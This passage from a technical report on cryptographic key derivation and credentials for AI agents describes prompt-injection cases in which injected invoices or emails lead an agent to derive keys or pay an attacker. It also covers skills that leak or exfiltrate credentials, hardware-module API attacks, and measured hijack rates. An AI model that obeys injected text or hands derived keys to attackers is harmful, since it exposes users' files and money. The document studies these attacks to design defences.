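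Using one key for two purposes can be secure, but it needs its own proof. In the threshold wallets of Das and colleagues, each device would normally store one secret share for signing and another for deriving hardened children. To avoid doubling the storage, the devices use the same share for both. Erwig explains that separate proofs for the two methods did not cover this, so Das and colleagues defined the combination as a single scheme and proved it secure against an attacker who can request both signatures and derivations.

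## When the agent computes with its key for an attacker

The archive's receipt software revealed the key to the medical folder because it computed the HMAC of any text an agent submitted. Its designer can fix that by using a separate key for receipts. An orchestrating agent is a harder problem because deriving keys for others is part of its job.

A party that computes with a secret key on inputs that others choose, without revealing the key, is a key oracle. Suppose the orchestrator works with A, the key for /invoices, and the user has put a confidential settlement in /invoices/disputes. A careful designer has kept A away from the language model. The model can only call a tool that takes a folder's name and returns that folder's key, which the orchestrator passes to a sub-agent. One of the invoices contains text from an attacker, claiming that an outside auditor needs the disputes folder.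 If the orchestrator goes along with this, the tool computes

f_A("/invoices" ‖ "/invoices/disputes")

and the orchestrator sends the result to the attacker. The attacker has not learned A and still cannot compute the key for /invoices/2026. But anyone with the disputes key and a copy of the encrypted files can read the settlement.

### Inputs that the guarantee excludes

Chan's PRF game tests the player only on an input it has not already submitted. Without that restriction, no function would qualify as a PRF, because the player could submit x, then choose x again as the test input and compare the two strings. It would be wrong only if a random string happened to match the function's earlier answer, so with 256-bit outputs its advantage would be 1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶.

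As with the receipts, the definition does not protect a key that the tool has already computed for the attacker, and a stronger function would not help.

Unrelated keys remain safe, but in a key tree, a single derived key can let the attacker derive every key below it. Limiting the number of derivations therefore helps little unless the tool also refuses labels near the top of the tree.

The theft may also leave the user with no record, because no server takes part in deriving the disputes key and the tool may not log requests for it.

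### Deriving, signing and decrypting

How much an attacker gains depends on what the agent computes for them:

| The agent's computation | What the attacker gets | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving a key | A credential that works without the agent | Until the owner replaces the key or the service stops accepting it |
| Signing a request | One action | The permission ends with the action, but its effects may not |
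| Decrypting a file | The content of that file | Permanently, since nobody can recall a copy |

Deriving keys is usually the most dangerous computation an agent can do for an attacker, because the attacker then no longer needs the agent. Even if the user discovers the injected text and shuts down the orchestrator, the attacker still has the disputes key. Re-encrypting the folder under a new key protects later files, but not the ones the attacker has already copied.

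If the agent only signs requests, the attacker has to persuade it again for every action, and the service can inspect each request before acting on it. But one action may be enough. An agent that signs a request to create a new API key has given the attacker a lasting credential, and a presigned link to a file can work for days. With macaroons, signing and deriving are the same computation, because each signature is the key for the next one. An orchestrator that adds a caveat to its macaroon and sends the result to an attacker has given the attacker a credential, even though it followed the rules for narrowing.

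An agent that decrypts files for an attacker reveals the current files but gives the attacker no way to open later ones. That limit may help very little if the files include a settlement or a medical record, because a single disclosure can do the harm.

### The agent that still holds the parent

Giving sub-agents narrow keys does not reduce what the orchestrator can derive. Suppose the sub-agent with B, the key for /invoices/2026, reads a poisoned invoice. The sub-agent can expose only that year's invoices, but the report it writes for the orchestrator may repeat the attacker's text. The orchestrator then reads that text while it can use A, the broader key. The attacker has reached A through the report, even though the sub-agent cannot compute A from B.

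Bucci and colleagues suggest a remedy for the confused deputy that also helps here. Someone with permission to query many resources should first delegate to herself access to the one she needs, then use only that access in her request. In the archive, before any agent opens an invoice, ordinary software could derive keys for the folders the user named. It would give each agent its own keys without sharing A. The orchestrator would have to ask if it later needed another folder.

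This reduces flexibility, because the agents most exposed to strangers' text can no longer create narrower credentials by themselves. The loss seems small for a task with a known list of folders, but it is larger for an open-ended task, in which the orchestrator finds out what it needs by reading.

### PINs from a locked box

Banks faced a similar problem decades before AI agents. In a cash machine system that IBM launched in 1977, the bank computed each customer's PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret key. The secret key served as the parent key, the account number as the label, and the PIN as the derived secret. To keep PINs from their own programmers, banks put such keys in security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that carry out a fixed set of commands. A programmer could send commands to the module but could not read the keys inside.

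*API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that valid commands in an unexpected order could defeat the protection a security module gives its keys. In one widely used design, the module treated the PIN key as the same type as the keys it shared with cash machines. A programmer could therefore use the PIN key in a command meant for the others, and get the module to encrypt an account number under it. This produced the customer's PIN, even though the key never left the module and the encryption worked as designed.

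Bond and Anderson observe that people tend to assume encrypted data is no longer sensitive, but in this case the encrypted data was the secret. The output of any tool that returns derived keys is also secret, because it opens a folder even though it looks like random text.

Other command sequences exposed the keys themselves. In an experiment, Bond and Anderson extracted the master key from a module used in prepaid electricity systems. They found some of the flaws by inspection and the PIN flaw with a program that mapped how each command transforms keys and data, then searched the combinations for undesirable results.

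Bond and Anderson's repairs mostly keep operations separate. Keys with different purposes need different types. If each child key is bound to its parent, as in the electricity module, compromising one parent exposes only its direct children. Loading a key from several people's shares should be a single uninterrupted operation, so that nobody can save a partial result and use it elsewhere. They also blame the number of commands, which had reached about 150 in a newer IBM device, partly because it had to remain compatible with older ones. An agent can accumulate tools in the same way, and reviewing each tool separately will not reveal what an attacker could do by combining two of them.

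### A standard that allowed conflicting roles

PKCS#11 is an industry standard for the commands that software sends to smartcards, USB security tokens and larger hardware modules. The software refers to a key by a handle, a name that reveals nothing about the key's value. Each key has attributes that determine how it may be used. According to the standard, a key marked "sensitive" stays secret even if malicious software has intercepted the user's PIN.

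Jolyon Clulow showed in 2003 that this was not true. A device can encrypt one key with another, which engineers call wrapping, so that the owner can safely move the encrypted key to a second device. The simplest flaw arises when the device lets the same key both wrap other keys and decrypt ordinary data. The device may then decrypt a wrapped key as if it were data and return it unencrypted.

In *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*, Delaune, Kremer and Steel examined how restrictive the standard has to be to prevent such attacks. They wrote its main key-management commands as logical rules and used a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach, to look for any sequence of commands that revealed a sensitive key. They assumed the attacker could send any command at any time, which is also a sensible worst case for an agent under prompt injection.

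The searches found attacks on seven of the ten configurations tested. When no key could both wrap and decrypt, they found a previously unknown attack in which the attacker imports a key of their own. After the combination of roles behind that attack was forbidden, they found another. One configuration was safe as long as it contained only ordinary secret keys, but adding public-key pairs made it vulnerable again. No search took longer than eleven minutes, even on the computers of the time.

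When public-key pairs were present, the configurations that withstood attack combined two repairs. The device refused to give a key both roles in any of three conflicting pairs, and only keys that a security officer had marked as trusted could wrap sensitive keys. The trusted keys needed the same protection, because otherwise an attacker could export one and use it to obtain the rest.

These safety results cover only a handful of keys, and Delaune and colleagues warn that weaknesses in particular encryption methods could defeat a configuration that is safe in the model. They also left out the standard's command for deriving keys. Because adding a command can only expand an attacker's options, their results cannot show that derivation on these devices is safe.

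### Tests on real devices

Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens*, tested whether such attacks worked on real devices. Their tool, Tookan, works out which functions a device supports, builds a model of it, searches the model for attacks and then tries them on the device. Of the 17 commercial tokens tested, 9 were vulnerable, and the other 8 offered severely restricted functions.

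The count includes more than one kind of failure. secgroup, the Venice research group that helped develop Tookan, lists the results by device. On six devices, the first flaw Tookan found was that the token returned a sensitive key when software asked for its value. Those manufacturers had failed to follow the standard, so these results are weak evidence about unexpected combinations of permitted commands. Better evidence is that every device that let software export sensitive keys in wrapped form was vulnerable to some attack, and the rest mostly stayed safe by leaving that function out.

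Bortolozzo and colleagues also produced a secure configuration that needs no new cryptography, so removing functions is not the only option. Secgroup describes two of the repairs on the page for its demonstration software. The device can limit the combinations of roles that a key may ever have. It can also bind a key's attributes to it on export, so that nobody can import the key twice with conflicting roles. One-way derivation allows another repair, in which the device gives an imported key no role of its own and derives from it one key for decrypting and another for wrapping.

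Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, used separate user roles to stop an attacker who controls an application from exploiting the known flaws. They proved the configuration correct with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, which is strong evidence that careful design can keep keys inside the hardware. But the application still has to use its keys, so an attacker who controls it can request whatever the application is allowed to request. For example, hardware that signs payments for an accounts agent will also sign a fraudulent payment if the agent requests it in the usual way.

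### Giving the key to a custodian

A designer can instead require separate approval for each use of the key. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol for this. The agent never receives the secret or any credential made from it. A component outside the agent, called the custodian, holds the secret and uses it only for operations the user has authorized.

Yu and colleagues require more than attenuation. The agent must not gain "reusable authority", which they define as the ability to cause more than one operation, whether with the original secret or something derived from it. The calendar key D fails this test however narrow its label is, and they object to macaroons for the same reason. The test is too coarse for comparing credentials, since a key that reads one folder for an hour fails just as an unrestricted API key does. But it does address the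 key-oracle problem, because an attacker can keep exploiting an agent only if the agent can keep using the key.

The protocol has three roles. The requester is usually the agent. The authorizer is usually a person with a passkey, a credential held in a phone or a security key, although another agent could fill the role. The custodian might be a program on the user's computer, an online service or a hardware module. A payment for invoice 31 would go as follows:

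1. The agent makes its usual call to the payment service, but puts a reference where the secret would go. Software outside the agent turns the call into a standard description, o, which includes the action, the account, the amount, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses.
2. The custodian adds a random number r, which works only once, and sends both to the user's phone.
3. The phone displays the operation. If the user approves, the passkey signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function and the label is a fixed text that names the purpose.
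4. In the same step, the passkey computes y = PRF(salt) with a key that never leaves it. The phone derives a second key, W, from y and sends W to the custodian with the signature, over a channel that the agent cannot read.
5. The custodian checks the signature, the expiry time and r. It then uses W to unlock its stored secrets, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

This design still uses one-way derivation, but the derived key goes to the custodian instead of the agent. The passkey is itself a key oracle, since it computes a PRF on a salt that the custodian supplies. It does this only when the user confirms, and injected text cannot provide that confirmation by itself.

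If the attacker changes the account number after the user approves the payment, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. If the attacker resubmits the approval, the custodian rejects it because r has already been used.

### Six proofs and a hardware requirement

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties. They consider the first four in this table essential and the other three extra protection against stronger attackers:

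| Property | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to an approval by the authorizer | Proved |
| Operation binding | An approval covers only the operation described in it | Proved |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can exceed the approved number of uses or the expiry time | Proved |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the agent does not reveal the secret | Proved |
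| Confidentiality under storage breach | Stealing the custodian's stored data does not reveal the secret | Proved |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period does not expose those of another | Proved, if the service cancels old secrets when the user replaces them |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory during an operation does not reveal the secret | Depends on hardware that isolates the memory |

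For the approval itself, the proof bounds the chance that the custodian accepts a request the user did not approve, or accepts the same r twice, by

N·ε_sig + ε_cr + q²/2^λ.

Here N is the number of passkeys, ε_sig the chance of forging one passkey's signature, ε_cr the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, q the number of requests, and λ the length of r in bits. With a million requests and a 128-bit r, the last term is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

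Software cannot secure the custodian's memory in the same way, because the custodian has to decrypt a secret to use it. It unlocks its whole store for each operation, so an intruder who reads the memory at the right moment could take every stored secret. Yu and colleagues recommend hardware isolation to prevent this. A designer could also limit the loss by giving the custodian derived keys instead of root keys for services that accept derived keys.

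The proofs assume that the description of each operation includes everything that affects its outcome. If a payment service accepts an optional currency field and the description omits it, a user might approve 4,800 dollars while the agent requests 4,800 pounds. The signature would be valid for both. This resembles giving two permissions the same label, and someone has to rule it out separately for each service the custodian supports. Yu and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand and leave computer checking to future work. Such a check would be worthwhile because automated searches found many flaws in PKCS#11 after experts had tried to repair it.

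The standard version of the protocol also signs with P-256, the elliptic curve that one of December's reports described as broken. A forged signature alone would not be enough, because the custodian also needs W to unlock its store. But the method for sending approvals between devices also uses P-256, so an attacker who could break the curve might recover W from a recorded message and then forge further approvals.

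In a test on one machine, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, 0.76 milliseconds more than a direct call with an ordinary token. The test used a software imitation of a passkey and excluded the time a person takes to read and approve a request. If each approval takes ten seconds, the user will spend more than half an hour approving 200 payments.

### When the user approves a harmful payment

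Suppose the agent reads an email in which an attacker claims that a supplier has changed banks. The agent proposes paying $4,800 for invoice 31 into the attacker's account. The phone displays the amount and the account number correctly. The user, who is expecting the invoice and doesn't remember the old account number, approves the payment.

The custodian then makes the payment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this as one of the protocol's limitations, and all seven properties can still hold. The agent never saw the secret, the user approved the operation, and the custodian carried out exactly what the phone displayed.

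The protocol still limits the loss to one payment of $4,800 into that account. The attacker cannot raise the amount, repeat the payment or use the secret elsewhere. An agent with a derived key for payments of up to $5,000 could have paid the attacker repeatedly until somebody noticed. The attacker also has to deceive a person, not just a model, but this is a real obstacle only if the person knows something that the model does not. A display that showed "this supplier's account number is new" would help more than one that showed only the number.

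Frequent approval requests weaken the obstacle further. Bucci and colleagues describe "May I?" fatigue, in which users click OK without thinking and then grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions. They recommend asking only about risky or preplanned situations. Yu and colleagues leave open how much approval people can manage with realistic agents.

The protocol lets one approval cover a list of operations. It also offers standing grants, which permit unlimited uses until they expire. Yu and colleagues intend these for low-risk repeated work, such as reading an inbox, but a standing grant lets an attacker use the custodian as a key oracle again. Injected text can get the agent to request any message the grant covers, and the custodian will fetch it. The attacker cannot steal the mailbox credential, but the messages reach the agent, which may pass them on. Calls that use none of the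 user's credentials, such as a public web search, do not go through the custodian, and an agent can put private text in a search query.

Some limits work even when the attacker has deceived both the agent and the user. Bond and Anderson describe machines that sell prepaid electricity in student unions and village shops, run by operators the power company does not fully trust. A tamper-resistant processor in each machine holds the keys for the local meters and counts the electricity sold. When the count reaches the credit limit, the machine stops selling until the distributor sends an encrypted message to reload it. A custodian can also keep a count, which a derived key cannot do by itself. With a limit of $5,000 a month, the custodian would refuse a second fraudulent payment of $4,800 in the same month, even if the user had approved it.

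## What a leaked derived key gives away

An attacker who steals a derived key no longer has to persuade an agent or a user to do anything. If the key is a bearer credential, it works for the thief as it did for the agent. The thief can use it from any computer to access the key's whole branch until the verifier stops accepting it. This doesn't require inverting the one-way function, but according to the security proofs, the loss is still limited to that branch.

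### Exposure at each level of the archive

Suppose the user's encrypted archive has ten top-level folders. Each contains a folder for each of ten years, and each year contains twelve monthly folders. Counting the root, that makes 1,311 folders. The loss depends on which key leaks:

| Leaked key | Folders it opens | Share of the archive | Future folders it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, the root key | 1,311 | 100% | All |
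| A, for /invoices | 131 | 10% | Any under /invoices, such as 2027 |
| B, for /invoices/2026 | 13 | 1% | Any under /invoices/2026 |
| The key for /invoices/2026/march | 1 | 0.08% | Any under that month |

A leak from the orchestrator, which holds A, therefore exposes about ten times as many folders as a leak from the sub-agent with B. A leaked root key exposes ten times as many as A does. If the keys for 2025 and 2026 both leak, the thief can open 26 folders and no others. A leaked data key, without its derivation secret, exposes only the files stored directly in its folder.

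Folder counts are a crude measure of harm, since one medical record may matter more than ten years of invoices. The table also applies only if the derivation rule keeps a leaked child key from exposing its parent. In a Bitcoin wallet with non-hardened keys, a leaked child key can expose its parent.

### What the owner can still take back

If the stolen key authorizes requests, the service can start refusing it. The key is then useless, though the thief keeps anything already downloaded and some completed actions may be irreversible.

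A decryption key works without a verifier, so nobody can refuse it. The thief also needs the encrypted files, so a storage server that blocks downloads still offers some protection. But if a thief copied the whole archive in June, when all of it was unreadable, and steals B in December, the thief can immediately read every 2026 invoice in the June copy. The owner can do nothing in December to prevent this, even by re-encrypting the folder.

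### Leaks from agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace. They searched the instructions and code for risky handling of credentials and found 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with a Claude Code agent in an isolated container, using fake keys with unique markers to trace any leak.

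Each skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times with an attack hidden in the material it read, such as an instruction in a web page to output the agent's API key. The tests flagged 1,427 skills. Three reviewers compared each flagged skill's behavior with its advertised purpose and confirmed leakage in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 of these to be careless and 83 malicious.

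The researchers call 466 of the 520 skills exploitable because they leaked credentials while running. The other 54 only contained credentials that developers had left in the published code. The most common leak, found in 394 skills, was through ordinary program output. Developers print a token while testing and forget to delete the line. The agent's software then passes the output to the language model, where an attacker may be able to extract the token with a prompt injection. In addition, 68 skills sent credentials to servers that attackers controlled, and some of these skills may also have printed credentials.

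These results show that the skills would expose a real key, but not that anyone has stolen one. An attacker would need one more step to get a key out of the model's context, except where the malicious skills send keys out directly.

Chen and colleagues classified the credentials by type rather than by how much access they gave, so it's impossible to tell from their figures how much damage derivation would have prevented. A careless skill would print a derived key just as it would any other, but whoever read it would get access to only one branch. Derivation helps less against a malicious skill, because many agent frameworks let a skill read whatever the user's own programs can read. One skill advertised weather forecasts while its code sent the user's credential file to an attacker. Giving the agent a narrower key doesn't help if the parent key is in that file.

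Deleting a leaked key from the code does not remove every copy. After developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects.

### Working keys on public websites

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for credentials to 14 services and checked with each service whether the credentials worked. They found 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for an average of 12 months. Many were in JavaScript files, where build tools had copied a server's secret settings into code that every visitor downloads.

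They also found that the 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. Individual tokens opened between 0 and 3,496 repositories. If each token had covered only one repository, the 119 tokens would have opened at most 119, or about 1% of the actual total. This reduction would come from the narrow permission, regardless of how the token was made. One-way derivation would help by letting customers make narrow tokens themselves, but only if GitHub accepted them.

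Some owners thought their keys gave less access than they did. A developer of firmware for radio transmitters, used in drones and toys, first said that an exposed token could only read public code. The developer then checked and found that it gave full access, which a thief could have used to alter the firmware sent to manufacturers. Another company had deliberately published an AWS key that it said could only add data to one stream. It accepted that someone might submit junk or run up its costs. If the company described the key correctly, the narrow permission made a permanent leak tolerable.

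Counts of strings that look like keys are much weaker evidence. Demir and colleagues' scanner flagged about two million candidates, of which fewer than one in a thousand worked. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI agents' social network Moltbook, reports 572 matches for API key patterns from 101 agents, but a match may be an expired or invented key. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes working keys, including one for Google's Gemini, in the published code of tools that agents can connect to. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often keys leak.

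Security companies publish larger numbers. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reported 23.8 million leaked secrets in public GitHub code during 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this is a vendor's measurement, not a census. The total depends on what the detector recognizes and how it treats duplicates, and detecting a secret does not prove that it worked or that anyone used it. Kenney and colleagues work for a company that sells credential storage, so they have no obvious commercial reason to downplay the figure.

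### The Context.ai and Vercel incident

In March 2026, Context AI discovered an intruder in its cloud servers. The company had offered office software whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), published in April, reports that the intruder probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites. According to Context AI, at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the software with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings seem to have allowed.

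According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then decrypted environment variables, which are settings where customers' software often keeps its keys. Vercel says the affected variables were not marked as sensitive, but it told customers to treat any API keys, database credentials and signing keys among them as exposed. It also warned that deleting a Vercel project was not enough, because a stolen key could still work at the service that issued it. Vercel declared the incident closed on October 16.

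The attack began with a broad token. A token limited to the documents the employee wanted help with would probably have confined the loss to those documents, although neither company explains exactly how the attacker got from the token to control of the account. One-way derivation could have produced such a token, but so could OAuth, which already lets an application request limited permissions. The failure was that the company's settings let an employee approve everything at once.

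Derivation might have helped more at the end of the attack. Neither statement says how much access the customers' keys gave, but a customer who stored only a key for one database table in their settings would have lost less than one who stored an administrator's key.

### Dates and short lifetimes

A designer can make a request key expire by putting the date of use into the derivation. The calendar service's key D covers December's appointments and has no expiry date. The user's software could keep D and give the agent only

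D₅ = HMAC(D, "use on 2026-12-05").

On December 6, the service computes the key for the new date and D₅ no longer matches, so the service needs no list of cancelled keys. Signature Version 4 uses daily keys in a similar way, though S3 accepts them for a week.

The user's software has to include the date in the derivation before it gives the agent a key. If the agent holds D and computes the daily keys itself, a thief who copies D can compute them too. The drawback is that the user's software has to be running each day to issue a new key, and any task that continues past midnight needs the new key.

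Atallah, Blanton and Frikken (2007) combined time periods with a hierarchy of decryption keys, so that a user's key opens one class of data, and the classes below it, for a given interval. A leaked December key then does not open January's files, but the owner has to encrypt each period's data under a different key.

Short lifetimes are effective against leaked keys that go unnoticed. The average key in Demir and colleagues' study was public for 12 months, and a key that expired after an hour would have been useless for almost all of that time. Short lifetimes are less effective against a malicious skill, which can send a key to the skill's author within seconds, leaving plenty of time to download a folder.

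Frequent renewal also has a drawback. An agent that works for eight hours with five-minute keys needs 96 of them. Computing them with HMAC is almost instant, but something with a longer-lived credential has to stay available to issue them, and that credential becomes the more valuable target. One skill in Chen and colleagues' sample, for Google Workspace, printed both the access token and the refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. A thief with the refresh token could try to get another access token, however short the first one's lifetime.

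### Replacing a key

Rotation means replacing a key with a new one. In a key tree, running the derivation again is not enough, because it always returns the same key for the same label. If A leaks, the user has to change the label, for example by adding a version number:

A₂ = f_R("/" ‖ "/invoices;version=2").

This also changes every key below A. The user must re-encrypt 131 folders and send new keys to every agent that should keep its access. The root key and the other nine top-level folders are unaffected. If R had leaked instead, the user would have to replace it and re-encrypt all 1,311 folders.

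Some services use "rotation" for something much smaller. AWS's key management service holds upper keys that encrypt data keys, which encrypt the data. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* explains that rotating an upper key does not replace the data keys or re-encrypt any data, so it does nothing about a compromised data key. AWS tells customers who need to re-encrypt data in its S3 storage service to read and rewrite each object. For a disk volume, they have to copy the data to a new volume, stop the traffic during planned maintenance, switch the volumes and delete the old one.

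Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016), in *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*, simulated such changes using real organizations' permission records. Removing one person from one role in a medium-sized organization could take hundreds or thousands of encryptions, even though their design postponed re-encrypting old files. They used public-key methods, which are far slower than HMAC, so their running times do not apply directly to a key tree. But the tree's owner still has to find all the affected files and send out the new keys.

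Postponing re-encryption leaves old files exposed. *The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) describes REED, a system with two ways to revoke access. Lazy revocation uses the new key only for new files, while active revocation also re-encrypts the affected files immediately. REED's current key yields all the earlier keys but none of the later ones. An authorized user therefore needs to keep only one key, but a thief who gets that key can open every older file that the owner has not re-encrypted.

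### Revocation lists

A service can refuse a credential before it expires by checking the credential's identifier against a revocation list. For derived keys, the label can serve as the identifier, so listing one label blocks its whole branch. This also locks out honest agents in that branch until the user issues new keys.

In a chain of signed tokens, the verifier can see every token from the root down. Niyikiza suggests that a future companion to the agent-token draft could use this visibility to cancel one token and all its descendants without affecting the agent's unrelated tokens. Another Internet-Draft, IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), includes real-time cascading revocation.

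The drawback of a revocation list is that every verifier must be kept up to date. If a verifier downloads the list every ten minutes, a thief may have up to ten extra minutes of access. If it checks each request with a central server instead, agents cannot work when that server is down. Short credential lifetimes help keep the list small, because the service can delete an entry once the credential expires.

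Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the leak and acting on it. After Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of exposed keys, the number of keys visible on the websites fell by 50% within two weeks, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After nearly six months, 660 still worked. Removing a key from a web page does not protect the owner from anyone who already has a copy, including an archived one. Expiry requires no action from the owner after the leak.

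### Proof of possession

Dates and revocation limit how long a stolen credential works. Proof of possession aims to make a copy useless from the start. The OAuth standard for this is Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). The agent generates a key pair, and the server binds the agent's token to the public key. For each request, the agent uses its private key to sign the method, the address, the time and a unique identifier. A thief who finds only the token in a log cannot produce that signature.

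Niyikiza's draft has a similar requirement, but the signature covers the tool and the exact arguments. A thief who intercepts a signed call to read one report therefore cannot turn it into a call to read another. The thief could resend the same call, so the draft recommends that verifiers accept only signatures dated within 30 seconds of the current time, before or after, which leaves a window of about a minute. For payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, the verifier must also keep a record of the signatures it has accepted.

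The agent has to store a private key and sign every call with it, and clocks have to agree. If an irreversible call could go to any of several verifiers, they also need a shared record of used signatures. Signature Version 4 offers some of the benefit without a key pair, since a log of the agent's requests contains signatures but not the key.

Proof of possession would help with many of the leaks that Chen and colleagues found, since a printed token would be useless without the private key. But software can leak private keys too, and one skill in their sample wrote an RSA private key to a temporary folder that other programs on the computer could read. At Context AI, proof of possession would have stopped the intruder only if the company had kept the private keys where the intruder could not use them.

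Neil, a reviewer who replied to Niyikiza's announcement of the draft, noted that deriving a token leaves its parents valid and that only the last token in the chain appeared to require proof of possession. He asked what would stop an agent from sending the root token back to the orchestrator. The draft blocks direct use of a parent token because the verifier requires a signature from the private key that belongs to the last token presented. An agent with a copy of the orchestrator's token cannot produce that signature, but it might still persuade the orchestrator to make the call, which is the confused deputy problem again.

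### Misuse by the agent that holds the key

Proof of possession shows that a request came from something that controls the private key, but not why the request was made. If instructions injected into an email lead the agent to send a file to an attacker, the agent signs the request as usual, and the verifier receives a valid signature from the right holder. For this reason, Yu and colleagues count DPoP-style tokens among those that leave reusable authority with the agent, and propose a custodian instead.

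Without a copy of the private key, the attacker needs the agent's cooperation for each request, unless the agent is allowed to delegate. Under Niyikiza's rules, an agent could sign a child token that has all the agent's permissions and is bound to the attacker's public key. The attacker could then use that token without the agent's help until the token expired. The issuer can prevent this by setting the maximum depth of the chain so that the agent cannot derive further tokens.

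Niyikiza lists five threats that the draft does not mitigate:

| Threat | What an attacker or a faulty component can still do |
|---|---|
| Malicious or compromised root issuer | Issue tokens with any permissions, which verifiers will accept |
| Compromised verifier | Skip the checks or accept forged tokens |
| Actions within the permitted arguments | Make harmful or excessive calls that the token allows |
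| Stolen private key | Use all of the agent's permissions until its token expires |
| Extraction of the model's weights, instructions or context | Predict or manipulate what the agent will do |

Once a token is narrow, most of what a prompt injection can achieve is limited to actions within the permitted arguments. The draft does not limit how often an agent makes permitted calls or in what order. For that, Niyikiza recommends rate limits, audit logs and monitoring of the agent's behavior, which have to operate outside the token.

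## What controlled tests of agent credentials show

Rate limits and monitoring have to catch whatever a hijacked agent does with a valid token. How much they have to catch depends on how often attackers hijack agents and how much a hijacked agent can do with its credentials. Researchers measured both in 2026.

### How often attackers succeed

Fixed attacks, which are reused unchanged, now rarely work on leading models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares them with near-target attacks, which try to make an agent do its assigned task wrongly rather than do an unrelated one. It covers seven models on AgentDojo, a standard set of banking, travel and office tasks for agents with tools.

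Other tests give the attacker more tries. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan that allows 15 attempts. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated purposes. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to log a set of vital signs. Sixteen attacking agents exchanged notes and tried up to 320 versions of the injected text, receiving a score after each.

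| Test | Tries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on AgentDojo, seven models | 1 | 0% to 2.2% |
| Near-target attacks on AgentDojo, same models | 1 | 3.4% to 16.4% |
| Near-target attacks on AgentDojo, same models | 3 | 7.5% to 32.4% |
| Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Google DeepMind's swarm, Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Google DeepMind's swarm, Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |
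| Google DeepMind's swarm, three open-weight models | 320 | 99% |

The swarm's results may overstate the danger to ordinary users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and the attacker's goals were harmless, which gave a model fewer signs of an attack. Few real attackers get 320 scored attempts at the same inbox, although they could practice on their own copy of the agent. But attackers are improving along with the models. Gemini 4 Argon resisted at least 96% of the attacks by every weaker model within 150 tries, but 87% of those by another copy of itself.

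Results also vary between models in ways that are hard to predict. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average, but the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Even the low rates are too high for an agent with a powerful key. If Gray Swan's 2% rate carried over to real inboxes, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 10,000 agents would hijack about 200 of them. Designers therefore have to plan for what happens after a hijacking.

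### How far a hijacked agent can reach

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that the attacker controls everything the agent's model writes. They tested four attacks:

- Injected text gets an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker, as a confused deputy.
- The attacker steals a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- Injected text gets an agent to seek or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
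- The attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task needs.

The tests ran these four attacks against two systems. In the default system, the main agent holds a single broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools, and the model decides whether an action is allowed. All four attacks succeeded against it, as expected when the attacker controls the model and the model is the only safeguard.

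This baseline is crude, but it resembles common practice. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none has built-in authorization. They ran the test on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a stronger specification, which covers short-lived tokens that work for only one server. But Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

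All four attacks failed against the second system, which adds a broker, about 160 lines of Python, between the agents and their tools. The broker issues HMAC tokens that resemble macaroons. When an agent delegates a task, the broker makes a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the sub-agent's identity. It also checks every tool call without consulting a model.

The broker can stop a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something the token doesn't permit. For example, if an agent has a token for paying suppliers, the broker would let it pay an attacker posing as a supplier.

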